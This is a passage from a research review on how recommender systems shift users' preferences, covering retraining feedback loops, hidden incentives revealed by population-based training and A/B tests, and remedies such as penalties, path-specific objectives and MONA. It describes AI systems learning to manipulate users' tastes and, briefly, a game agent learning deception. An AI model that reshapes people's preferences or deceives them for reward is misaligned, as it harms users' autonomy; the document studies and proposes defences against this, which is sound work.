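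Accuracy contributes to preference drift because a recommender with exact information about what someone likes keeps showing the same few things. Enough random exploration slows the drift, but a little noise sped it up by helping the Oracle find items that reinforced themselves faster. Growing the catalogue at a constant rate also stopped both bandits from pushing interests ever further, but it did not stop the Oracle.

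Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a person's reaction to one item to predict their reaction to similar ones. They analyse matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts a response from how well the two lists match. After each response, the system adjusts the user's list to make its predictions more accurate, but it does not plan ahead. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if users drift towards the kinds of item they already like, the system never settles, and its estimate of the user's preferences grows stronger at every step.

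Part of this result comes from the assumption about drift, which is that the user's true reaction is always somewhat stronger than the system's prediction. With moderate sensitivity, a user whom the system expects to like an item 62% of the time likes it 69% of the time. Once the system has learned 69%, the user has moved on to 75%, and the system can never catch up. The proof shows what follows if people behave this way, but it doesn't establish that they do.

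*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) reaches a milder conclusion. It studies a contextual bandit that treats users' preferences as fixed even though its recommendations change them. Under some conditions, the bandit still learns what the population likes, but the more it exploits what it has learned instead of exploring, the more it can polarise preferences in the long run. The abstract of *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) also states that even myopic systems can cause systematic, undesirable preference shifts.

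### Retraining on the results of earlier recommendations

Retraining can produce side effects of its own. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference retraining makes by simulating 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four American metropolitan areas, using GPS records of people's real daily trips. Whenever a resident went out to eat, a recommender suggested 20 places within reach and the resident went to one of them. At the end of each simulated week, the researchers retrained the recommender on the previous four months of visits. In a control version, they trained it only once, on real visits.

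After about three years of weekly retraining, between 21% and 71% of the food venues no longer had any visits from the simulated residents, depending on the city and the algorithm. Without retraining, the range was 5% to 30%. Weng and colleagues calculate the share of the loss that retraining adds as

$$\frac{U_{\text{in}} - U_{\text{out}}}{U_{\text{in}}}$$

where $U_{\text{in}}$ is the proportion of venues without visits when the recommender keeps retraining and $U_{\text{out}}$ is the proportion when it doesn't. If the two were 60% and 20%, retraining would account for two thirds. The actual share was between 55% and 75% for every algorithm in every city.

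None of the four algorithms plans ahead. The most accurate one ranks the places a resident has visited most often. The losses build up because a venue that goes four months without a visit drops out of the training data, and the recommender stops suggesting it. The usual test of accuracy on past visits can't detect this, since nobody in the data was following the recommendations. In Boston, a small change to the ranking that boosted less popular venues cut the number of unvisited venues by 54% to 75% and reduced accuracy by no more than 15%.

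The visits are simulated, and the residents have no tastes that could change. In the main version, they also follow the recommender on every food trip, which real people don't. The study is therefore evidence about how retraining changes which places the recommender suggests, and it bears on preferences only indirectly. If people acquire tastes through repeated encounters, as in Knight's model, they can't acquire a taste for places they never come across.

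*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) comes closer to measuring tastes. Over successive rounds of simulated recommendation, the lists shifted toward more popular items, and the mix of genres in users' profiles moved away from where it started. But, as with the playlist nudges, someone's profile can change without their taste changing.

Users' consumption can also narrow without the recommender's influence. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* used shopping data from Amazon and listening data from Last.fm to simulate two years of consumption, with recommenders retrained every month. Each user's consumption became less diverse over time under every recommender, and also when users ignored the recommendations altogether, because the simulated users made their own choices mostly from generally popular items and things they had consumed before. The concentration of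 purchases across the whole Amazon population is better evidence of the recommender's influence. Under one algorithm, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality between items and has a maximum of 1, ended at 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) treats repeated retraining as a kind of reinforcement learning. The population is the state, the new parameters are the action, and the reward depends on how well the model predicts the population that results. The highest reward may come from a population that has become highly predictable. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish between two ways a model can become more accurate, learning what a population is like and steering it towards something easier to predict.

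Ordinary retraining only learns from the latest data. It never compares the user populations that different parameters would produce. If engineers add a step that makes this comparison, the whole process can begin to steer the population, even though each refit is still short-sighted.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how this can happen. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it receives. The shift can be welcome. For example, a working collision alarm makes collisions rarer, which changes the data its own predictions depend on.

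Krueger and colleagues distinguish three properties of incentives. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance would explain, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

If a recommender could get more clicks over a month by first cultivating a new taste, the incentive to do so exists however engineers train it. Myopic training is supposed to hide this incentive from the recommender. Long-horizon training reveals it, but the recommender may still not pursue it if there is too little data or the model is too small. An audit that finds no manipulation therefore can't show that the incentive is hidden, since a larger model trained in the same way might start to pursue it.

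Krueger and colleagues usually prefer to hide the incentive rather than reward a recommender for keeping people as they are, because they don't want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

To find out whether a training method really hides such incentives, Krueger and colleagues built tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. One is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both would do better if they cooperated. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous choice:

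| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting earns it 0.5 more now. Defecting also lowers its reward at the next step by 1, because the learner will be in the top row instead of the bottom one. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 a step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating is worthwhile if the discount factor is above 0.5. If the discount factor is zero, the learner should defect every time.

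The learner passes this test by defecting, because cooperating is equivalent to a recommender giving up a click today to change what the user will click on tomorrow.

REINFORCE, the algorithm that YouTube has used, passed the test when the researchers set its discount factor to zero. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to the training settings. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, even though each still trained only on its immediate reward.

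The learners cooperated because selection compares their current rewards, which depend partly on what each learner did earlier. If one learner in a population of cooperators starts to defect, it earns 0.5 once, and selection may copy it. After that it earns −0.5 at each step while the cooperators earn 0, so selection removes it. A larger population makes it more likely that some learners will start out cooperating by chance.

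A second test found the same problem in simple prediction. The learner forecasts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best forecast is zero for both. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but those trained with population-based training often did, making a worse forecast now for an easier task later.

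Q-learning failed the prisoner's dilemma test even without an outer loop. With a discount factor of zero, it failed in three of the first five runs, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, and in ten of all 30 runs. Krueger and colleagues had given the learner one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its first "previous choice" to cooperate. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

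The failures occur because the learner credits its current action with the effects of its previous one. It can't see its previous choice, so it judges each action by the average reward that followed. If both rows of the table were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the learner mostly repeats whichever action currently has the higher estimate, so it tends to cooperate just after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and to defect just after defecting, when the reward is −0.5.

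A recommender could make the same mistake. Suppose an old version happened to show some users topic B ten times in a row, and their chance of a click rose from 0.3 to 0.8, as in the example. The log would record a click rate of 65% for B, against 50% for topic A. A myopic recommender with no record of how often each person had seen B would start showing B to newcomers. As their taste for B grew, the new data would seem to confirm that choice. The recommender would cultivate the taste just as one that plans ahead would. Detailed user histories make this mistake less likely but don't rule it out.

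### Selection among news recommenders

Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each recommender is a small neural network trained by supervised learning to predict which article a user will click on. Whenever it puts an article at the top of a user's page, users of that type become more interested in its topic. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them.

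In each of 20 trials, 20 recommenders learned in separate copies of this world that began with the same users. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones. The researchers also ran matching trials without selection.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. Since accurate recommenders cause more drift anyway, Krueger and colleagues also compared the two groups at the same level of accuracy. The recommenders under selection caused less drift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive that selection reveals.

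This reading is reasonable, but the comparison is confounded because drift itself makes users easier to predict, which raises accuracy. Krueger and colleagues also emphasise that the drift is built into their setup. The result depends on some of their settings too. For example, users' loyalty has to change faster than their interests.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation 100 times. When they changed the scoring so that selection no longer rewarded changes in interests, the interests drifted less, with little loss of accuracy, so the incentive had caused some of the original drift. But much of the drift remained, and even completely random recommendations caused some. They conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are unlikely to do harm.

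### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and at every step they all move to the next copy. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy it has already used before the next round.

When learners swap environments in the prisoner's dilemma, one that cooperates immediately loses 0.5 and leaves the better row of the payoff table to whichever learner arrives next. Selection no longer favours cooperation because it helps a competitor. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, although it could still reach 20% with only ten learners and selection at every step. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from cooperating, because a learner that keeps moving finds conditions that another learner created and so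 stops crediting its own action for them.

In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the speed or extent of drift under selection. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuited to the task. The copies start out alike but diverge as each set of users changes, so swapping keeps giving a recommender users whose interests don't match what it learned elsewhere.

Farquhar and colleagues add that swapping only weakens the incentive, because the recommenders eventually return to the same users. With 20 copies, this happens after 20 steps, and by then only two rounds of selection have taken place. In their own runs, swapping slowed learning at first, which made it look effective. Later, the variety of users made the recommenders more accurate, and interests drifted further. Even perfect swapping could have removed only the incentive. Interests would still have shifted, because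 in this simulation anyone who sees an article at the top of the page becomes more interested in its topic, whichever recommender put it there.

### Company experiments as an outer loop

Few companies are likely to run population-based training on their users, but most large platforms do something similar with A/B tests. Engineers give a new version of the recommender to a random group of users and compare its results with the current version's. If the new version does better, everyone gets it, and the engineers start testing changes to it.

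Many of these tests measure long-run results. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, writes that platform leaders care most about whether people keep coming back, and would give up a substantial amount of engagement to improve retention. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time in 2012 reduced clicks in the short run but increased retention in the long run. *Save, Revisit, Retain* reports a two-month test at Pinterest in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, that measured whether people returned to things they had saved. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that companies often tie employees' performance measures to engagement, which gives staff a personal stake in which version wins.

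A/B tests may reveal an incentive that myopic training hides, but this is an inference, since Krueger and colleagues didn't study company experiments. The inference seems sound, though limited. Each version of the recommender may learn only from immediate clicks, but the company keeps the version whose users were more active weeks later. If one version shifted people's tastes so that they came back more often, the company would tend to keep it, even if nobody knew why it did better.

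The strength of the effect depends on how long the test runs. In the example of topics A and B, the version that shows B loses if the test stops before the fifth showing and wins if it continues past it. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes some tests that last several months and others that last only days or weeks. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) notes that tests are usually much shorter than the life of the system, and that a new version starts with users whom the old one attracted. Changes that take years would therefore have little influence on which version wins.

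Selection is probably weaker in practice than in the simulations for other reasons too. Population-based training copies a learner's parameters directly, including any that happen to change people profitably. But a company that refits its model every day mostly selects designs, such as the weights in a scoring formula, which affect users' tastes less directly. Engineers also propose changes for their own reasons, and a version can be selected because it serves people's existing tastes better.

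Like a longer horizon, selection on retention can discourage clickbait. Cunningham reports that long-run retention usually rose when Facebook tested showing less low-quality material, but that cutting back on abuse, hate speech and extremely partisan politics often reduces retention. In a large experiment on a Facebook video recommender, however, Kalimeris and colleagues found that showing users less potentially objectionable content increased engagement by up to 2%. These results don't show whether anyone's tastes changed.

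A company could apply the idea behind context swapping by moving users at random between versions every day. No version would then benefit much from the changes it had made to its users. But the company would lose most of its ability to tell which version was bringing people back, which is the reason for running a long test.

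## Planning ahead without profiting from changed preferences

A recommender trained only to get the next click can't learn that clickbait drives people away, and companies' experiments may restore the incentive to change people's tastes, which this short-sighted training was meant to remove. Two groups of researchers have tried letting the recommender plan ahead but changing how it is rewarded. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues penalise a recommender for moving people away from the tastes they started with or would otherwise have had. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the reward as if the recommender's choices had no effect on anyone's tastes.

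### Learning how tastes move from a log of choices

A platform's log records the menus people saw and the items they picked, but not their preferences. To get from one to the other, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model, a rule for how likely someone with given tastes is to pick each item. Theirs is a version of the conditional logit model from economics:

$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P(s = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^\top u}$$

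As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, $u$ lists the person's tastes, $x$ lists the item's attributes, and $x^\top u$ is how much the person likes the item. $P(s=x)$ is the item's share of the menu $s$. The number $\beta$ sets how consistently people pick what they like best. If a menu holds two items with $x^\top u$ equal to 0.8 and 0.2, the person picks the first 65% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 92% when it is 4.

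The researchers then train a neural network on the log:

1. The network reads a user's menus and picks up to some point.
2. It outputs a probability for each set of tastes the user might have at the next step.
3. The choice model combines those probabilities with the next menu to predict what the user will pick.
4. Training adjusts the network to make the item the user actually picked more probable.

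In symbols, the prediction is

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u_{t+1}} P(x_{t+1} \mid u_{t+1}, s_{t+1})\; P(u_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

where the choice model supplies the first factor and the network supplies the second. The network never sees anyone's tastes. But if people who get a lot of jazz go on to pick jazz more and more often, the network can fit the log only by predicting that their liking for it grows.

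This inference depends heavily on the choice model. A listener whose share of jazz picks rises from 65% to 92% may like jazz more, or may like it as much as before and have become more decisive. Carroll and colleagues argue that inferring tastes without assuming some choice rule is too hard. As a partial check, they suggest comparing several choice models, since a bad one tends to predict new choices worse. In their tests, a somewhat wrong model did nearly as well as the right one, and a more wrong one did worse. A model fitted to choices also captures only one expression of preference. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that what people appear to prefer varies with whether they choose, rate or price the options.

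### Forecasting the effects of a new recommender

Designers can use the trained network to estimate how a recommender would affect people before they deploy it. They start from a real user's history and use the network to estimate the user's tastes. The new recommender proposes a menu, the choice model samples a pick from it, and both go into the history as if they had happened. Repeating this gives one possible future, and averaging many futures gives a forecast of the user's tastes at each step.

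But the users in the log have already used the old recommender. If it made someone a partisan, a forecast that starts today uses their partisan tastes as its starting point. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate a user's initial tastes from their later choices. A further network uses that estimate to predict what the user would be like now if they had used a different recommender from the start.

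The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose tastes they could look up. They trained the networks on 7,500 histories of ten choices each. The forecasts were nearly as accurate as exact calculations using the simulation's own rules, and they reproduced how tastes would develop under a random feed. The random feed was a fairly easy case, because half the log came from a recommender that showed the same random mix 80% of the time. A platform would want forecasts for recommenders that behave quite unlike its old ones, and its log would contain less relevant data for those. The estimates of what users would have been like under another recommender were somewhat less accurate.

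### A price on changing people

Carroll and colleagues subtract two penalties from ordinary engagement. Each uses their distance measure $D$, the extra value that the chosen items have under the user's current tastes compared with other tastes:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t\right] - \nu_1 D(u, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u, u^{\text{rnd}})$$

Here $u_0$ is the user's initial tastes, $u^{\text{rnd}}$ is the tastes they would have developed under a random feed, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the size of the penalties. Each distance contains the engagement term, so when $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ add up to less than 1 the objective is equivalent to maximising

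$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t + \nu_1'\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2'\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

The recommender's reward for an item depends on how much the user likes it now, how much they would have liked it at the start, and how much they would have liked it after a random feed. The experiments weight the three equally, with $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set to one third.

In the example of topics A and B, such a penalty can remove the incentive to cultivate a taste for B. Over ten showings, B brings 6.5 expected clicks and A brings 5. Suppose the objective also includes a term of equal weight for clicks judged by initial preferences, which are 0.5 per showing for A and 0.3 for B. If we leave out the random feed for simplicity, A scores 5 + 5 = 10 and B scores 6.5 + 3 = 9.5, so the system now does better by showing A.

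Over twenty showings, B scores higher again, at 20.5 to A's 20. The weight on initial preferences would have to be at least 1.5 to keep A ahead however far ahead the recommender planned. With a long enough horizon, a recommender may still score higher by changing preferences, despite the penalty. Kanwal and Tran's budget for influence would instead forbid changes above a fixed total, however much they raised the score.

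### What the penalty cost in simulation

In the main simulation, each user's tastes are a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users expect future menus to resemble the current one, and their tastes drift towards those that such menus would satisfy. This rule is adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users also choose more consistently when their tastes are near 80°, where $\beta$ reaches 1, or near 270°, where it reaches 4. Consistency raises engagement. In the earlier two-item menu, the average liking for the chosen item is 0.59 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.75 when it is 4, even though the person likes each item the same amount in both cases.

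Carroll and colleagues trained myopic recommenders with a discount factor of 0 and long-horizon ones with a factor of 0.99. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Value of chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
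| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead without a penalty raised engagement by 31% over the myopic recommender, but users ended up with items that were worth nothing by their initial tastes. When the penalty was added, the same kind of training led to recommendations that users would have valued at the start.

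The penalty reduces engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. This cancels everything planning had gained and leaves the penalised planner with less engagement than the ordinary myopic recommender, so a company that cared only about engagement would do better to stop planning than to plan with this penalty. The penalised planner has the highest sum, but it was trained to maximise that sum, so its score is evidence that the training worked, not that users were better off.

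The distance measure can also be negative. For the penalised planner, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93, whereas a recommender that left people's tastes unchanged would score zero. The negative score means that the items users chose would have suited their initial preferences better than their current ones. The objective can therefore reward a recommender for serving tastes that users no longer have.

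A real platform couldn't look up its users' tastes, so the researchers also trained recommenders inside the learned model of users and then tested them on the simulated users. The penalty still raised the value judged by initial preferences, from −1.24 to 5.61, and reduced engagement by 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48. The loss was smaller mostly because the unpenalised recommender did worse when it had to learn from an imperfect model.

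The model's forecasts were least reliable for the recommender that changed people most. The items chosen under the unpenalised planner scored −1.83 when judged by preferences under a random feed, but the model estimated 1.48. For the penalised planner, the true score was 4.43 and the model estimated 4.41. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a company that approved any recommender with a positive forecast would have approved the unpenalised planner despite its negative true score.

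These numbers are not estimates of what a real platform would lose. The researchers invented the rules by which users' preferences change, supplied the correct choice model in the main tests, and deliberately chose a setting in which shaping preferences is profitable. They expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, for instance as people's beliefs about the world change, and learning those patterns might take far more data. A platform where few tastes are much more profitable than others would presumably lose less from the penalty.

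### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues start from the difficulty of saying which tastes a person ought to have. They call part of a system's environment *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it, perhaps because, as with people's political views, there is no defensible way to rank its possible states. It is manipulable if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Designers can still specify rewards for everything else as usual, taking into account factors such as the cost of the bandwidth that videos use.

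To keep a system from using the delicate part as a means to its ends, they train it on a path-specific objective. This counts the effects of an action on later reward except those that pass through the delicate state. For a recommender whose users' tastes are delicate, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Pick a default, such as random recommendations, and estimate how the user's tastes would develop under it.
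2. For each possible recommendation, work out the later rewards. Let everything except taste respond to the recommendation, and let taste follow the default course.
3. Train the recommender to choose whatever scores highest.

Farquhar and colleagues write the resulting score as

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\, a}$$

where $a$ is the action under consideration, $\pi$ is the policy for later actions, and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the course the delicate state would take after the default action $\bar a$. In a causal influence diagram, this amounts to deleting the arrows that lead from the system's action to the delicate state. No path then runs from the action through people's tastes to the reward, so by the theorem of Everitt and colleagues there is no instrumental control incentive.

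In the example of topics A and B, holding taste at its starting value gives A a score of 0.5 per showing and B a score of 0.3, so A has the higher total for any number of showings.

The default can be a policy that the designers trust, a simple rule for how tastes usually develop, or the assumption that tastes stay as they are now. The trusted policy is the most principled but requires a good simulation, and all three have the usual problems of choosing a baseline. When the effects in question play out over several steps, experiments can't measure them, because nobody can observe a user who saw one feed but has the tastes that another feed would have produced. Designers have to estimate these effects with a model, much as Carroll and colleagues do.

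### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route, beside a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
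| Barge | The person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate calculates rewards as if the person stayed on the path. In that calculation, barging doesn't open the short way, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, because its calculation now starts with the person in the river. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes barged by accident. Its average reward rose to 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for barging, which was not part of training, the ordinary agent scores −1, the path-specific agent scores 1, and the one that sometimes acts at random scores 0.9.

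Here a designer could have trained the agent with the penalty for barging, but the method is meant for cases such as political opinion, where nobody can specify the right penalty.

A recommender that has unintentionally changed a user's tastes can still benefit from the change. The objective gives it no incentive to change tastes or to reverse changes it has already made.

### Removing the motive from news recommenders

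Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger and colleagues' news simulation and changed the scoring to a path-specific objective. They treated users' interests as delicate but not users' loyalty, since a service may reasonably earn loyalty by being good. The recommenders trained as before, but the score used to choose which of them to copy was now calculated as if interests had followed a default course.

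The experiments covered all three kinds of default. In one, interests stayed at their starting values. In another, they developed as they would under random recommendations, and in the third, each user's favourite topic became slightly more appealing at every step. All three reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, with the random-recommendation default reducing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy hardly changed, loyalty developed as it had before, and training took less than 15% longer.

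Interests in this simulation drift even under random recommendations, and none of the defaults could stop that drift. Farquhar and colleagues would say that these interests are not *stable*, their term for a delicate state that unintended influence is unlikely to harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and others push them in many directions. Liu and colleagues' experiments with slanted menus give this some support, at least over short periods. Less settled tastes may be more vulnerable, as Porcaro and colleagues' study of electronic music suggests.

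Side effects can also push preferences in one direction. If the posts that most interest someone today also radicalise them, a recommender will keep choosing those posts even if it isn't rewarded for the radicalisation. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raise a related objection using the example of a mobile game. The game matches a new player against a much better one who carries a flashy, expensive sword. The new player loses, blames the loss on the sword and buys one. Designers could remove the incentive for this trick by predicting purchases from the player's original opinion of the swords.

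But the match also teaches the player about the game, which affects purchases too. Armstrong and Gorman argue that if knowledge and opinions tend to change together, a system rewarded for its effect on knowledge can learn to behave as though it were manipulating opinions. The developers of the incentive framework replied that they had never meant to imply that a system with no incentive to influence something would leave it unchanged, and they adopted the term "instrumental control incentive" to make that clearer. The objection seems to apply to the news recommenders as well. If outrage made users both angrier and more loyal, a recommender rewarded for loyalty would still get more reward by provoking it.

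### What each method gives up

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post describes a case where a recommender gets far fewer clicks by ignoring its influence on users' preferences. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a user who doesn't click on one leaves. Users have a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but anyone who does becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. The expected number of clicks is 0.97 for five cat posts and 2 for five panda posts. A recommender that ignores the change in preferences estimates only 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cats and gets about half the clicks it could have had.

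That may or may not be a loss to the user, and some services are meant to change the user. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a player who knows a hidden number can earn points only by influencing another player's guess. The first player usually profits from a correct guess, but a tenth of the time would profit more from a particular wrong one. Training on the path-specific objective prevented deception, but the player also learned nothing, because honest signals work through influence too. An alternative called shielding found the best honest strategy. It starts from a policy known to be honest and accepts only improvements that pass a check for deception. The check covered every possible situation, which is feasible in a tiny game but not on a video platform.

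An app meant to help someone enjoy exercise would have the same trouble as Sahbane and colleagues' player, because it gets no credit for increasing the user's liking for workouts if that liking is treated as delicate. A music service that treats liking for a song as delicate can't learn to stop playing the song for a while before listeners tire of it, though it can react once they have. Designers could exclude boredom from the delicate state, but they would then have to separate boredom from taste in the data. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) gives another reason for a recommender to account for its influence. In its model, harmful material exists only outside the platform, which uses its own suggestions to try to keep users away from that material. The best suggestions differ greatly depending on whether users' preferences are fixed or respond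 to what they see.

The penalty and the path-specific objective also give different results when a user's tastes change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. For example, a friend's enthusiasm might raise a user's chance of clicking on topic B from 0.3 to 0.6, while A stays at 0.5. With equal weight on current and initial preferences, A scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and B scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the penalised recommender keeps showing A. A path-specific recommender that holds tastes at their present value shows B. This respects the user's new interest, but showing B also increases that interest further, and the recommender does nothing to limit the increase. The penalty therefore protects better against side effects but is more likely to keep people tied to their old tastes.

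In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues place both methods in the same family, which scores the system's actions by the preferences people would have had without it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

As before, $R_\theta$ is the rating given by a person in state of mind $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. This fits the path-specific objective better than the 2022 penalty, which also counts current and initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that such a system can't be rewarded for helping people improve on the course they were already on. It can still be rewarded for influencing them, since the people they would otherwise have become might want things that require changing them, as the reluctant poet did.

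Relying on initial preferences can also keep people from changing their minds. If someone is already a conspiracy theorist when they join, the best policy according to their initial preferences is to keep them one, and to win them back if they start to doubt. Updating the record of their preferences occasionally might not help, because they would just repeat that they like things as they are. Carroll and colleagues also consider a strict rule, under which the system may maximise current satisfaction only if people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

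*MONA* (2025) uses the same causal analysis to support a different compromise, in which an overseer does the planning. It trains an agent only on the immediate reward for each action plus the overseer's approval of that action, and the overseer may consider long-run effects. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues implies that the agent then has no incentive to control later states. An overseer of a music feed could approve a varied playlist because listeners will probably be glad of it in six months, and the recommender would gain nothing from what those listeners later did. But if a company trained the overseer to predict later engagement, its approval could again reward the recommender for changing people.

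### Evidence from real platforms

No published experiment seems to have tried either method on a platform's users, or fitted Carroll and colleagues' model of changing preferences to a real log and checked its forecasts. Newer simulations have more elaborate users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), language models simulate the users, each with a profile, a memory of past choices and periodic reflection that updates the profile. These users can change without an explicit formula, but how they change still depends on the language model and its prompts, not on observations of people over months.

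Kuaishou released the KuaiRand dataset, for which it sometimes replaced one video in a user's recommendations with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these random recommendations with ordinary ones for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos over 17 days in 2022. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of a video people watched, ordinary recommendations averaged 0.34 and random ones 0.13.

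The comparison uses the same people and videos on both sides, so the gap probably reflects how well the ranker matches videos to viewers more than any change in taste. Zhang and colleagues don't measure preference change, but their results show how easily an analyst could mistake other effects for it. After they removed the overall gap, about half of the remaining differences between content categories came from which videos the ranker showed most within each category. A model that used category averages to measure taste would wrongly count that effect as a difference in taste.

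Random insertions also don't provide the random feed that Carroll and colleagues' penalty requires. A user who gets an occasional random video still gets the rest from the platform's recommender, so the data can't show what their tastes would have become without it. Measuring that would require showing a group of users mostly random videos for months. Many of them would probably leave, since people watched so little of the random videos.

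How much a real platform would lose by using these methods depends on how much of the benefit of planning comes from changing users' preferences. At YouTube, a correction that let Chen and colleagues' system recommend several videos at once raised watch time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the published results don't isolate any gain from the effect of today's recommendations on tomorrow's user. The demonstrated improvements came from changes in which videos the system recommended. If that is typical, platforms could stop rewarding their systems for changing preferences and lose very little, but nobody has published the comparison needed to test this.

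## What is lost when adaptation is removed

The penalty and the path-specific objective change a recommender's reward but leave its adaptation in place. A blunter remedy is to remove some of the adaptation. A recommender that shows everyone the same list can't steer different users towards different preferences, and one that doesn't plan ahead has much less incentive to change users' preferences at all. How much is lost depends on which of the four kinds of adaptation is removed, and on whether the loss is measured by how much people use the service or how much they like it.

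### The same list for everyone

Recommendations account for about 80% of the hours people watch on Netflix, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimate that far less viewing than that would be lost if the recommendations stopped being personal.

The researchers fitted a model of daily choices to the records of two million American users and about 7,000 titles. Each day, a user in the model plays one title or nothing. A title's appeal depends on what the user has watched before, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it, which varies with the title's position on the page. To estimate the bonus, the researchers treated small differences in what Netflix showed similar users as accidental. They then checked the model against a five-week experiment in which Netflix showed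 each of eight groups, with about a million users each, more titles of one kind and fewer of the others. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with how they actually switched.

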